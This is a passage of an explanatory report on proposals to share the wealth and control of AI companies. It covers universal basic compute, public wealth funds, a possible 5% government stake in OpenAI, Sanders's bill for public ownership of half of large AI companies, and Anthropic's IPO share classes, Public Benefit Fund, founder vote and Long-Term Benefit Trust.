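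Compute might keep its value if cash loses it, but Altman's own predictions suggest that cash could buy more of some things and less of others. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected a "forever deflationary world", in which falling prices let a fixed sum of money buy more each year. His 2025 essay predicts that many goods will become much cheaper but that land may become much more expensive. In that case, tenants would still need to pay rent, and landlords may have no use for tokens. Santens (2026), an advocate of basic income, makes a similar point about public services, arguing that nobody tells stockholders they will receive food or housing instead of a dividend because they can't be trusted with cash.

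### Who would end up with the compute

Altman's plan lets people resell their slices, which helps those who need money more than AI but also lets large buyers collect them. Growiec and colleagues warn that if citizens receive capital, they must not be able to transfer or accumulate it, or the policy will stop reducing inequality. A permanent claim on compute carries the same danger, because people in debt would sell early and the buyers would keep the income for good.

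A compromise would let people sell each month's tokens but not their right to future ones. Everyone would keep an income, but much of the compute would probably still go to large companies. In the example above, OpenAI's heaviest user could use up the monthly allowances of 1,000 people. Altman told customers on the livestream covered by Axios that the cost of tokens had become a "huge issue", so there would be plenty of buyers. People who sold every month would in effect have a basic income that rose and fell with the price of tokens.

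People who kept their tokens could become dependent on the supplier. If the allowance works only on OpenAI's systems, someone who builds a small business around it could lose a lot if OpenAI retires a model or closes their account. This strengthens Weeks's objection that such benefits treat people as a company's customers rather than as citizens. A voucher that every AI company had to accept would reduce the problem because people could switch suppliers, much as they can spend food stamps at different stores. It would help less if only two or three suppliers existed and their rules were similar.

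OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the idea. Altman said at the BlackRock summit that the company's business would "look like selling tokens", and a government that bought tokens for everyone would be a very large customer. A Slashdot commenter compared this to the farm lobby's support for welfare programs that spend money on food. The comparison is fair if taxpayers buy the tokens at full price. But if OpenAI gave them away while it was short of capacity, it would give up sales. In his remarks, Altman didn't specify which arrangement he had in mind.

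Under a 2026 plan by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which Growiec and colleagues discuss in their survey, countries would agree on a limit to the total production of chips and robots and sell companies permits to build them. The revenue would go to the public in cash as a "Citizen's Dividend", while private owners would keep the machines. But governments would decide how much computing power companies could build. None of Altman's versions would share that decision. The plan depends on countries agreeing to the limit and closely monitoring the zones where companies build.

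## Public wealth funds and government stakes in AI companies

In his March 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", three years before he suggested universal basic compute, Altman proposed giving Americans company stock through an American Equity Fund. The fund would tax large companies and landowners every year and distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was discussing a government stake with the White House, and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to take half of every large AI company.

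### A tax that companies pay in shares

Under Altman's plan, companies above a certain valuation would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, not counting buildings, in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive cash and shares each year to use as they liked.

Altman preferred to tax market value because profits are easy to manipulate, an objection Yelizarova later raised to the Windfall Clause. Altman also wanted citizens and companies to have a common interest, since anyone who owns a share wants its price to rise.

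He estimated that after ten years the fund would pay each adult about $13,500 a year, on these assumptions:

- American companies were worth about $50 trillion in 2021, and privately held land about $30 trillion.
- Both values double within a decade.
- The new tax lowers both by 15%.
- There are 250 million adults.

In trillions of dollars, the yearly revenue is

(100 + 60) × 0.85 × 0.025 = 3.4.

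Dividing this among 250 million adults gives $13,600 each, close to Altman's figure. About $8,500 of it would be stock and $5,100 cash.

The payment is so large because the tax covers big companies in every industry and all private land. The payment doesn't depend on an AI boom, although Altman admitted he expected land prices to rise faster than in the past. The stock is worth $8,500 only if people can sell more than $2 trillion of it a year without pushing down the price.

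Altman didn't specify who would vote the shares. If they carried ordinary voting rights, the public could eventually gain a lot of influence. At 2.5% a year, citizens would hold about 22% of each taxed company after ten years and more than half after 28, provided that nobody sold. But many people probably would sell, since participants in the cash trial saved almost nothing, and the buyers would then get the votes. Altman wanted to stop people from selling or borrowing against their future payments, but they could sell shares they had already received.

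### The fund in OpenAI's 2026 paper

OpenAI raised the idea of public ownership again on April 6, 2026, in a 13-page paper called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". One of its 20 ideas was a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. According to the main passage, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would buy long-term assets, including stakes in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI. Every citizen would have a stake in the fund and could receive its returns directly. Gardels notes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all stock, so most people now gain little when share prices rise.

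OpenAI didn't specify where the fund's money would come from. Its paper suggests only that policymakers and AI companies "work together to determine how to best seed the Fund". The money could come from a tax, a donation or a transfer of stock, and the companies would pay very different amounts in each case. Gardels points to Altman's 2.5% tax as the source, but OpenAI didn't adopt it in the paper. OpenAI also didn't set a size for the fund or decide who would run it and vote its shares.

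The paper includes several ideas for giving people a voice, which OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarizes. Workers would have formal input into how their employers use AI. Representative groups of the public would take part in designing AI systems. Leading AI companies would adopt governance that makes them accountable to the public interest. None of these ideas depends on the fund, and workers' input would leave the final decision with the company. The paper's remedy for concentrated wealth and control is for people everywhere to be able to use AI in ways that give them influence at work, in markets and in politics. Altman usually gives the same answer, and its weakness is that the supplier still controls the system.

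OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to develop them. More than 400 people and organizations responded. On August 17, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects, which share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership, citizen investment and ownership through pensions. The Tax Foundation will study how to raise public revenue if AI changes the balance between wages and profits. Windfall Trust, which grew out of the Windfall Clause, will run working groups on economic policy in several countries. The projects last six months, and their results are due in 2027. OpenAI's descriptions of the projects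 don't mention who would vote a public fund's shares.

### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei gives an economic reason for governments to share more of the gains than they do now. Sharing usually involves a trade-off because taxes and benefits may slow growth. Amodei expects AI to make growth much easier and equality harder. If he is right, a government could accept somewhat slower growth in return for spreading the income, and the growth that remained would supply the tax revenue.

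In the accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026) sets out the measures for each of its three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals | What people would receive |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, insurance against falling wages, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep their workers | A small ownership stake, and help with changing jobs |
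| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments for basic needs, measures to slow the loss of jobs | Temporary income |
| Above historical peaks | Possibly basic income, AI sovereign wealth funds, part-ownership for workers and much larger investment accounts | Lasting income, and possibly ownership |

The United States already has investment accounts that the government opens for children at birth, but they can hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to extend them to adults, starting with young people and workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and to let the accounts hold stock in AI companies. It proposes this first, at the lowest level of unemployment, because investments take time to grow. An account that started with $1,000 and earned 7% a year would hold about $2,000 after ten years, which is little help to someone who loses their job next year. Anthropic acknowledges this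 and says the accounts would have to be combined with income support.

The framework's proposals are least definite for the highest level of unemployment, at which AI companies would probably pay the most. Anthropic lists higher taxes on capital gains, taxes on consumption, and levies on AI companies' tokens, computing power or revenue, but writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It promises to pay its fair share. According to the post that accompanied Amodei's essay, the company has so far committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship program.

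Unemployment is a reasonable trigger for income support, though pay can fall while people keep their jobs. Anthropic also recommends watching wages and labor's share of income. Unemployment would be a poor trigger for limits on company power, because an AI company could gain a great deal of influence over government while unemployment stayed at 5%. The framework comes closest to limiting company decisions at 10% unemployment, when Anthropic would support rules on how fast firms replace workers, as long as the rules applied to all firms.

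Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats later proposed a tax on large AI companies' tokens or revenue, Fortune (2026) reported on September 1. The rate would rise automatically if unemployment rose, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure and the care of children and older people. The proposal resembles the token tax that Amodei suggested in 2025. The House Democrats' tax would give the public revenue but no ownership or votes in the companies.

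### Talks about a 5% stake

OpenAI first raised the idea of a government stake with the White House more than a year before the public heard of it, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). In June 2026, President Trump confirmed the discussions and told reporters that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". On July 2, the *Financial Times* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, and that other American AI companies would give similar stakes, although it wasn't clear that they were willing.

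Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so the 5% stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The government would have paid nothing for it and held it through a new public fund, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Another possibility was to put the shares into "Trump accounts", the children's investment accounts that Anthropic wanted to extend to adults.

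The talks were at a very early stage. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government had bought its stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing law on chip subsidies, but no such law covers AI companies. There was also no federal fund to receive the shares. Trump had called for one in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a president cannot create one by executive order. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips still counted OpenAI among the companies exploring ways to share their profits, which suggests OpenAI had not closed a deal with the government by then.

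A 5% stake would give the government little voting control. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors through its special class of stock, so a holder of 5% of the ordinary shares couldn't elect any. The government might gain influence in other ways, such as regular meetings with executives, but it can already demand those as a regulator and a large customer.

### Sanders's plan for half of each company

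Bernie Sanders wants the public to receive money from AI companies and hold votes in them. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. The definition covers developers of large models, data centers, and makers of AI chips and advanced robotics. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) calls the bill a supercharged version of what Trump's officials were already discussing.

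Each company would pay the tax by issuing new shares to the government. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. The existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. A company with other lines of business would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, so that the public received half of the AI business alone.

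The government would receive half of every class of stock, including classes with extra votes. In the hypothetical $1 trillion company, the founders' share of the votes would fall from 50.1% to about 25%, and the public fund would hold 50%. Under the same rule, the fund would apparently receive half of the special stock through which the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so neither the fund nor the foundation would have a majority of that class.

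A seven-member commission would cast all the fund's votes. The president would choose the members from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Neither they nor their spouses could own stock in an AI company.

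*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an op-ed from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, promises the public "equal representation on each company's board", but Sanders' bill tells the commission to elect its representatives "in the largest number" that its shares allow. At most companies, the candidates with the most votes win, so a shareholder who casts most of the votes can fill every seat. If the fund votes all its shares and 80% of the private shares take part, the fund casts about 56% of the votes and could choose the whole board. If every private shareholder votes against it, the result is a tie, and the bill has no rule for ties. The fund would get about half the seats only at companies that let shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates.

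The fund's directors would also have unusual duties to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the company's solvency, even at the expense of its profits. Other shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so. In the invented company's dispute over an unsafe model, a board with a majority of such directors could stop the release. None of the other plans for a public stake would give the public so much direct control.

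The idea came from academics, who defend the tax in a piece for the LPE Project as a way to raise revenue and make the public "owners with a voice" inside the largest AI companies. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, whose authors wrote a book on AI and democracy, agrees with Sanders that concentrated power and wealth are the most urgent risk from AI, but rejects the fund as the solution.

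One problem is that the bill could discourage new investment, because whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of which belongs to the fund, and it sells new shares for $10 billion. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund's half is worth $55 billion. The new investors' shares are worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves $45 billion for the earlier private shareholders, who had $50 billion before. Those earlier shareholders break even only if the company turns the $10 billion into at least $20 billion of value. AI companies rely on raising enormous sums for computing power, so many of them would probably invest less or borrow more, since the bill doesn't tax borrowing. Sanders might accept slower investment, since he has said that Americans must be able to slow AI down.

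The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Roll Call (2026) thought it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The bill's findings overstate the support of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk by naming them as supporters of an AI sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic's June framework lists such funds among ideas the company isn't ready to advocate, and the bill quotes Musk only on government checks.

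### What the stakes would pay

The table divides each stake among the roughly 265 million adults in the United States. The fourth column shows a single payment from selling the whole stake. The fifth shows a yearly payment if the fund keeps the stake and earns 4% on it in cash.

| Total value of the company or companies | Public stake | Value of the stake | One payment per adult | Yearly payment per adult |
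|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5% | $50 billion | $190 | $7.50 |
| $852 billion (OpenAI, March 2026) | 5% | $42.6 billion | $160 | $6.40 |
| $1 trillion | 50% | $500 billion | $1,890 | $75 |
| $852 billion | 50% | $426 billion | $1,610 | $64 |
| $14 trillion (all companies under Sanders's bill) | 5% | $700 billion | $2,640 | $106 |
| $14 trillion | 50% | $7 trillion | $26,400 | $1,060 |

A 5% stake in OpenAI alone would pay each adult about $6 a year. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the payment would be $64. Even Sanders's fund would pay less than a tenth of the $12,000 a year that participants received in the cash trial.

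The $14 trillion comes from Sanders's own estimate. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, values the fund at $7 trillion and suggests paying out 5% of it each year. That would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for every American, including children. OpenAI makes up only about 6% of the $14 trillion, so most of the money would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and data center operators.

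To pay this from dividends, the fund would need the companies to pay out $700 billion a year for it to get $350 billion, because the other shareholders would receive half. A company that spends more than it earns can't keep paying such dividends for long. The fund could sell shares instead, but then it would lose votes. Congress would also have to approve the spending each year, and it could choose health care, education or housing over checks.

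The tax might also lower the valuations. Altman assumed in 2021 that a 2.5% annual tax would lower the value of companies by 15%. If investors reacted to Sanders's plan by valuing AI companies 30% lower, the payment would fall to about $720 per person. Sanders says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. Taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the checks would receive less.

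### When the regulator owns shares

A government with a stake in an AI company would profit from a company it regulates. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes DeHaven, who doubts that the government could stay neutral, because it also buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them.

Suppose a safety agency considers delaying an OpenAI model, and the delay would reduce the company's value by 10%, or $85 billion. A public fund with a 5% stake would lose $4.3 billion, about $16 per adult, while one with a 50% stake would lose $43 billion, about $161 per adult. A national government could easily ignore the smaller loss but would find the larger one harder to explain to voters, particularly if they were expecting payments from the fund.

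Defenders of public stakes can reply that governments already profit from the companies they regulate. The federal government collects $21 in corporate tax on every $100 of taxable profit, and a 5% owner would receive at most about $4 of the remaining $79. If the tax doesn't stop the government from regulating banks and drug companies, a small stake seems unlikely to stop it from regulating AI.

But the tax applies to every company, and a stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to favor OpenAI over its competitors. OpenAI's plan to include the other AI companies would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help a new company in which the government had no stake, and the government would still have a reason to go easy on the industry as a whole. A fund that invested in the entire economy, closer to the one in OpenAI's April paper, would give the government less reason to protect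 AI companies, because the fund would also own businesses that AI might harm.

The political conflict of interest may be more serious than the financial one, because an official might treat a company well in return for a $42.6 billion gift without considering the dividends. In July 2026 the White House was discussing the stake with OpenAI while deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. According to the *FT*, OpenAI wanted to clear political obstacles by giving the administration a financial interest. A week later, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reported that the company had changed its plans during discussions with the administration before going ahead with a release, though Altman didn't give details. There is no evidence that the offer affected the administration's decision, but outsiders would find it hard to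 tell if it had.

Sanders's bill addresses the conflict by requiring the fund's directors to put public safety ahead of profit. The commission would also have to publish its votes every quarter and couldn't use the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. These rules would help if the commissioners followed them, but they wouldn't bind Congress or the safety agencies, and voters might press both to protect their payments. Altman considered citizens' desire for rising share prices an advantage of his 2021 plan, but it could be a problem for a safety regulator.

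American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, has the opposite concern, that the government would interfere too much. It expects companies to compete for the White House's favor rather than for customers, and AI companies to use the government's seats on their boards to argue for rules that keep out new rivals. It also points out that the fund would own half of every competitor. If OpenAI cut its prices and took customers from Anthropic, the fund might lose as much on Anthropic as it gained on OpenAI, so it would have little reason to encourage competition. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating rival companies, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when directors at all of them share the same official goals.

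A fund without voting rights would avoid most of this interference, but it would still have the financial conflict and could not block a dangerous decision.

### Proposals and lobbying

Some critics consider OpenAI's plans a public relations exercise. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, responded to the April paper that such large social changes would take hard political work and were "not just going to emerge as an organic alternative". Leicht concluded that the paper provided cover for "regulatory nihilism", as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). In his view, a company can propose an ambitious new social contract that nobody is about to enact while resisting modest rules that a legislature might pass this year. In Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio calls the paper "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals".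 He objects that its idea of helping workers start businesses with AI gives the government no role and reads like a pitch for OpenAI's products.

OpenAI's political record lends some support to this criticism. The company's president, Greg Brockman, is the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that supports industry-friendly AI policy, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, is reportedly a driving force behind the group. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who wrote New York's AI safety and transparency law, the RAISE Act. OpenAI's April paper recommends audits of the most powerful models and a system for reporting incidents. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Goldman that he hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

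Calvin has also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's AI transparency law, SB 53, and of using its legal battle with Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode. He is a party to that dispute, so his account needs some caution. But he also called the April paper a real improvement on the company's earlier, vaguer documents.

Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI has a greater interest in the outcome than anyone else and has proposed rules that would leave it a lot of freedom. But she thinks OpenAI is right that governments are behind, and that people should take the paper seriously as a way to start the debate. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, agreed that the debate was necessary but said that senators had heard most of these ideas in 2023 and 2024. She thought a mechanism to carry them out was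 missing.

The 5% offer is more concrete than the paper. A gift of $42.6 billion in stock would cost OpenAI's shareholders money, and the company raised the idea privately long before it could win any publicity. But its motive is still unclear. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration, and other investors called it a PR stunt. If good relations with the White House let OpenAI release a model a few months sooner, the company might recover the cost of the gift.

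Leicht suggests that AI companies put their political money and lobbying skill behind the policies they say they want. OpenAI has so far spent $1 million in cash on the research grants. It could show more commitment by supporting a specific bill that would create a public fund and set the amount OpenAI must contribute. Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" in an article published the week the 5% figure came out and quoted by Axios. The campaign against Bores fits badly with that statement, even though Brockman's donations are his own.

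Anthropic's record matches its proposals better on safety rules than on money. Amodei says the company helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, and he now wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Such rules may also benefit Anthropic commercially, because customers who worry about safety may prefer it and smaller competitors may struggle to afford compliance. On the economy, Anthropic endorses investment accounts and better unemployment insurance, which taxpayers could largely fund, but it hasn't committed to a particular tax on AI companies. Its separate promise of stock for a public benefit fund is more specific than anything in the framework.

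### Everyone outside the United States

A national fund pays only that nation's people. The funds in OpenAI's paper and Sanders's bill would benefit Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. OpenAI says that a billion people around the world use ChatGPT. Most of them would receive nothing from either fund.

This is especially awkward for Sanders because his main argument applies to everyone. His bill's findings describe AI as built on the collective knowledge of humanity and conclude that "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". His summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes Altman saying something similar about the material companies used to train their models. A novelist in Nigeria or a programmer in Brazil whose work was used in that training has as good a claim as an American. If the fund's $350 billion a year were split equally among everyone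 in the world, each person would get about $43 a year.

Sanders can answer that Congress has a duty to American voters and that no world legislature exists to tax AI companies. A fund that pays some people is also better than none, and Congress could later spend part of the money abroad. But the countries with the greatest need may have the least social protection. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any, such as a pension or unemployment benefit. The company started with American policy because it is based in the United States and Americans use Claude the most, but it intends the principles to apply everywhere.

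The Windfall Clause would have sent money across borders, but apparently no one has signed it. Windfall Trust will use part of its OpenAI grant to set up an international working group on economic preparedness. Governments outside the United States can tax what AI companies sell in their countries or buy shares on the market. They would find it much harder to make an American company issue them free stock or give them seats on its board.

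## Owning shares without having a say

The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed with the White House would make the government a part-owner with very little influence over the company. Many ordinary shareholders have been in that position for about a century. In their 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means called this the separation of ownership from control, meaning that the people who own a company often don't run it.

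Berle and Means treated control as the power to choose a majority of a company's directors. They studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking and concluded that managers controlled 44% of them while owning little of the stock, which was spread among thousands of small shareholders who rarely acted together. In another 21%, someone kept control through a legal device such as non-voting stock. For example, the bank Dillon, Read controlled the carmaker Dodge Brothers, a $130 million company, with an investment of less than $2.25 million, because most of the other shares had no vote for directors. Unlike scattered shareholders with votes, holders of non-voting shares cannot organize to outvote the people in control.

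A company creates such arrangements by issuing several classes of stock, as the invented $1 trillion company did for its founders. At Meta, one class carries ten votes a share, and in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The average over the previous 45 years was about 10%.

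### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an initial public offering at $83 a share. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
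| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and the Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, and it also fills the three board seats that the trust does not.

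### What the Public Benefit Fund holds

On October 18, eight days before that filing, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund received 846,840,960 Class N shares, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and about $75 billion at the November 20 closing price of $88.91 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The 5% is a share of the company as of June 30, and the new stock Anthropic sold in the IPO has since diluted the fund's stake slightly.

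Anthropic has suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. It set up the fund as a limited liability company (LLC) instead of a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, and it ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. The drawback is that a company's subsidiary, unlike a charity, has no duty to use its assets for charitable purposes. A state attorney general can take a charity to court if it fails in that duty.

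Anthropic owns the whole fund, which owns part of Anthropic. While the fund holds the shares, the company is in effect holding its own stock, and its accounts exclude those shares from the number outstanding. Other shareholders give up value only when the fund donates the shares or sells them and spends the money. Anthropic's board decides when that happens and who benefits, until it approves a governance structure for the fund. The company promised to publish more about the structure in the following months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, tells investors to expect no dividends, so the fund can't rely on dividends for income in the meantime.

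The lack of votes makes little practical difference for now. Delaware law generally prevents a company from voting its own stock, even through a subsidiary, so the fund probably couldn't have voted ordinary Class A shares either. The lack of votes would matter more if the fund became independent or gave its shares away. Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when they pass to an unaffiliated owner, so a charity that received some could vote them. But even with a tenth of all Class A shares, the charity would cast only about 5% of the general vote.

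It is also unclear how the gift became final. Anthropic announced that the gift was subject to stockholder approval, and then reported in the S-1 that it had contributed the shares. Token Runner found no mention of a stockholder vote in the filing.

### The optional additions

Each time Anthropic's share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price, the board may add new shares to the fund equal to as much as 2% of the company. The closing price must have been above the new milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average over the last ten days must also be above it. The first addition cannot come before spring 2027.

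The table shows the most the fund could hold if the board added the full amount each time, the fund kept all its shares and Anthropic issued no others. It uses a total of about 16.9 billion shares, which is implied by the 5% figure.

| Share price | Fund's largest possible stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | 5.0% | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | 6.9% | $148 billion |
| $186.75 | 8.7% | $286 billion |
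| $280.13 | 10.5% | $528 billion |

Each addition raises the stake by slightly less than two percentage points because it also increases the total number of shares. At the last price in the table, Anthropic would be worth about $5 trillion.

In its announcement, Anthropic tied the additions to the company's value. In the S-1, it used the share price, which is a stricter test because a company can raise its total value just by selling more stock. Anthropic compares the additions to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public benefit instead. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because an executive who meets the targets can usually demand the shares, while the board can refuse to add anything to the fund even if the share price triples.

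### The founders' pledge and the founders' vote

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will be dedicated to the public good. The fund accounts for 5%, and the rest comes from earlier promises. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and about half of the employees have pledged shares, which the company matches. The match cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025.

The company doesn't break down the other 15%, but Lichtenberg's figures allow an estimate of the founders' part. He reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own about 1.68 billion shares, or about 10% of the company, worth $139 billion at the offer price. Giving away 80% of those shares would transfer about 8% of the company, leaving around 7% for the employees and the match.

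The founders' gifts would be worth about $112 billion, the figure given in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The founders can change their minds, and nobody has the right to sue for the money, as an outside body would have had under the Windfall Clause. The amount depends on what the shares are worth when the founders give them away.

If all seven founders keep their word, their ownership of Anthropic will fall from about 10% to about 2%, but they will still control 50.1% of the general vote. That 50.1% is attached to the single Class F share, which gives no right to profits and which new stock cannot dilute. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in how the Class F share votes. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still win any general vote on which they agreed.

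The founders hold the Class F share through an LLC and decide by majority how to vote it. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four people can therefore decide a general vote. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

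The founders did not have this majority before the IPO. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the earlier board, on which common shareholders elected two directors, preferred shareholders one and the trust four. The founders' voting power increased within weeks of the 5% gift.

Two charities own Anthropic shares but have no vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the documents filed with the S-1. They let Dario Amodei vote the charities' shares. This adds little to the founders' power while they agree with one another. But if they split and the Class F share followed the Class A vote, Amodei's votes on the charities' shares would count.

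### What the trust can decide

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, although Zinner notes that one of those seats has an additional approval requirement. The trust, not the founders, therefore controls Anthropic by Berle and Means's definition.

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the IPO. The four trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They also choose new trustees themselves, so the public has no vote on who serves.

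At OpenAI, the Foundation that appoints the directors also owns about a quarter of the company. Anthropic has split these roles between a fund that holds non-voting stock and a trust that has votes but owns no stock. Trustees who gain nothing from a rising share price can judge a risky release more impartially than owners who would profit from it. Berle and Means worried about the opposite problem, that managers without much stock would neglect the owners.

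*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a new model was unsafe, they could stop it only by persuading the directors to act or by replacing those who refused.

The trust's majority also depends on whether it fills its seats. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was empty. According to loops, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie.

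Mowshowitz thinks that the founders will largely run Anthropic while they hold the Class F share, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which they lose if they go to work for a rival. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left, but thinks it is better suited to ensuring good governance than AI safety. His view can be reconciled with the trust's powers because one founder is chief executive and another chairs the board, so the directors whom the trust appoints depend on the founders for much of what they know about the company. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which side has more power until the two disagree about something important.

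### Why Amazon and Google have no general vote

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the IPO and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. Each stake is far larger than the fund's, but both companies hold Class N shares, whose holders Anthropic describes as primarily strategic business partners. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power and also develop AI models that compete with Claude, so votes would give them influence over a customer that is also a rival.

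Holding votes might also attract scrutiny from competition authorities. In November 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided not to pursue Google's partnership with Anthropic because it did not believe Google had gained material influence over the company. That conclusion would have been harder to reach if Google had held a large block of votes.

Amazon and Google have other sources of influence, however. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have rights under their contracts that their shares don't give them, through terms such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to pressure Anthropic, but Anthropic needs their chips, so it would have to take their wishes seriously. The Public Benefit Fund owns the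 same class of stock as Amazon and Google, but it has nothing that Anthropic needs.

### The case for founder control and the case against it

Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, describes the arrangement as a way to insulate them from market forces. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) says the structure borrows heavily from the data company Palantir and is meant to protect the safety mission.

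The reasoning is that a responsible AI company will sometimes have to delay a profitable model. Investors who lost money from the delay could vote for directors who would release it, or accept an offer from a buyer who would. They can't do either if the founders have most of the votes. Separating votes from stock may also make the founders more generous, because giving away shares wouldn't reduce their influence over a company they consider important for humanity's future.

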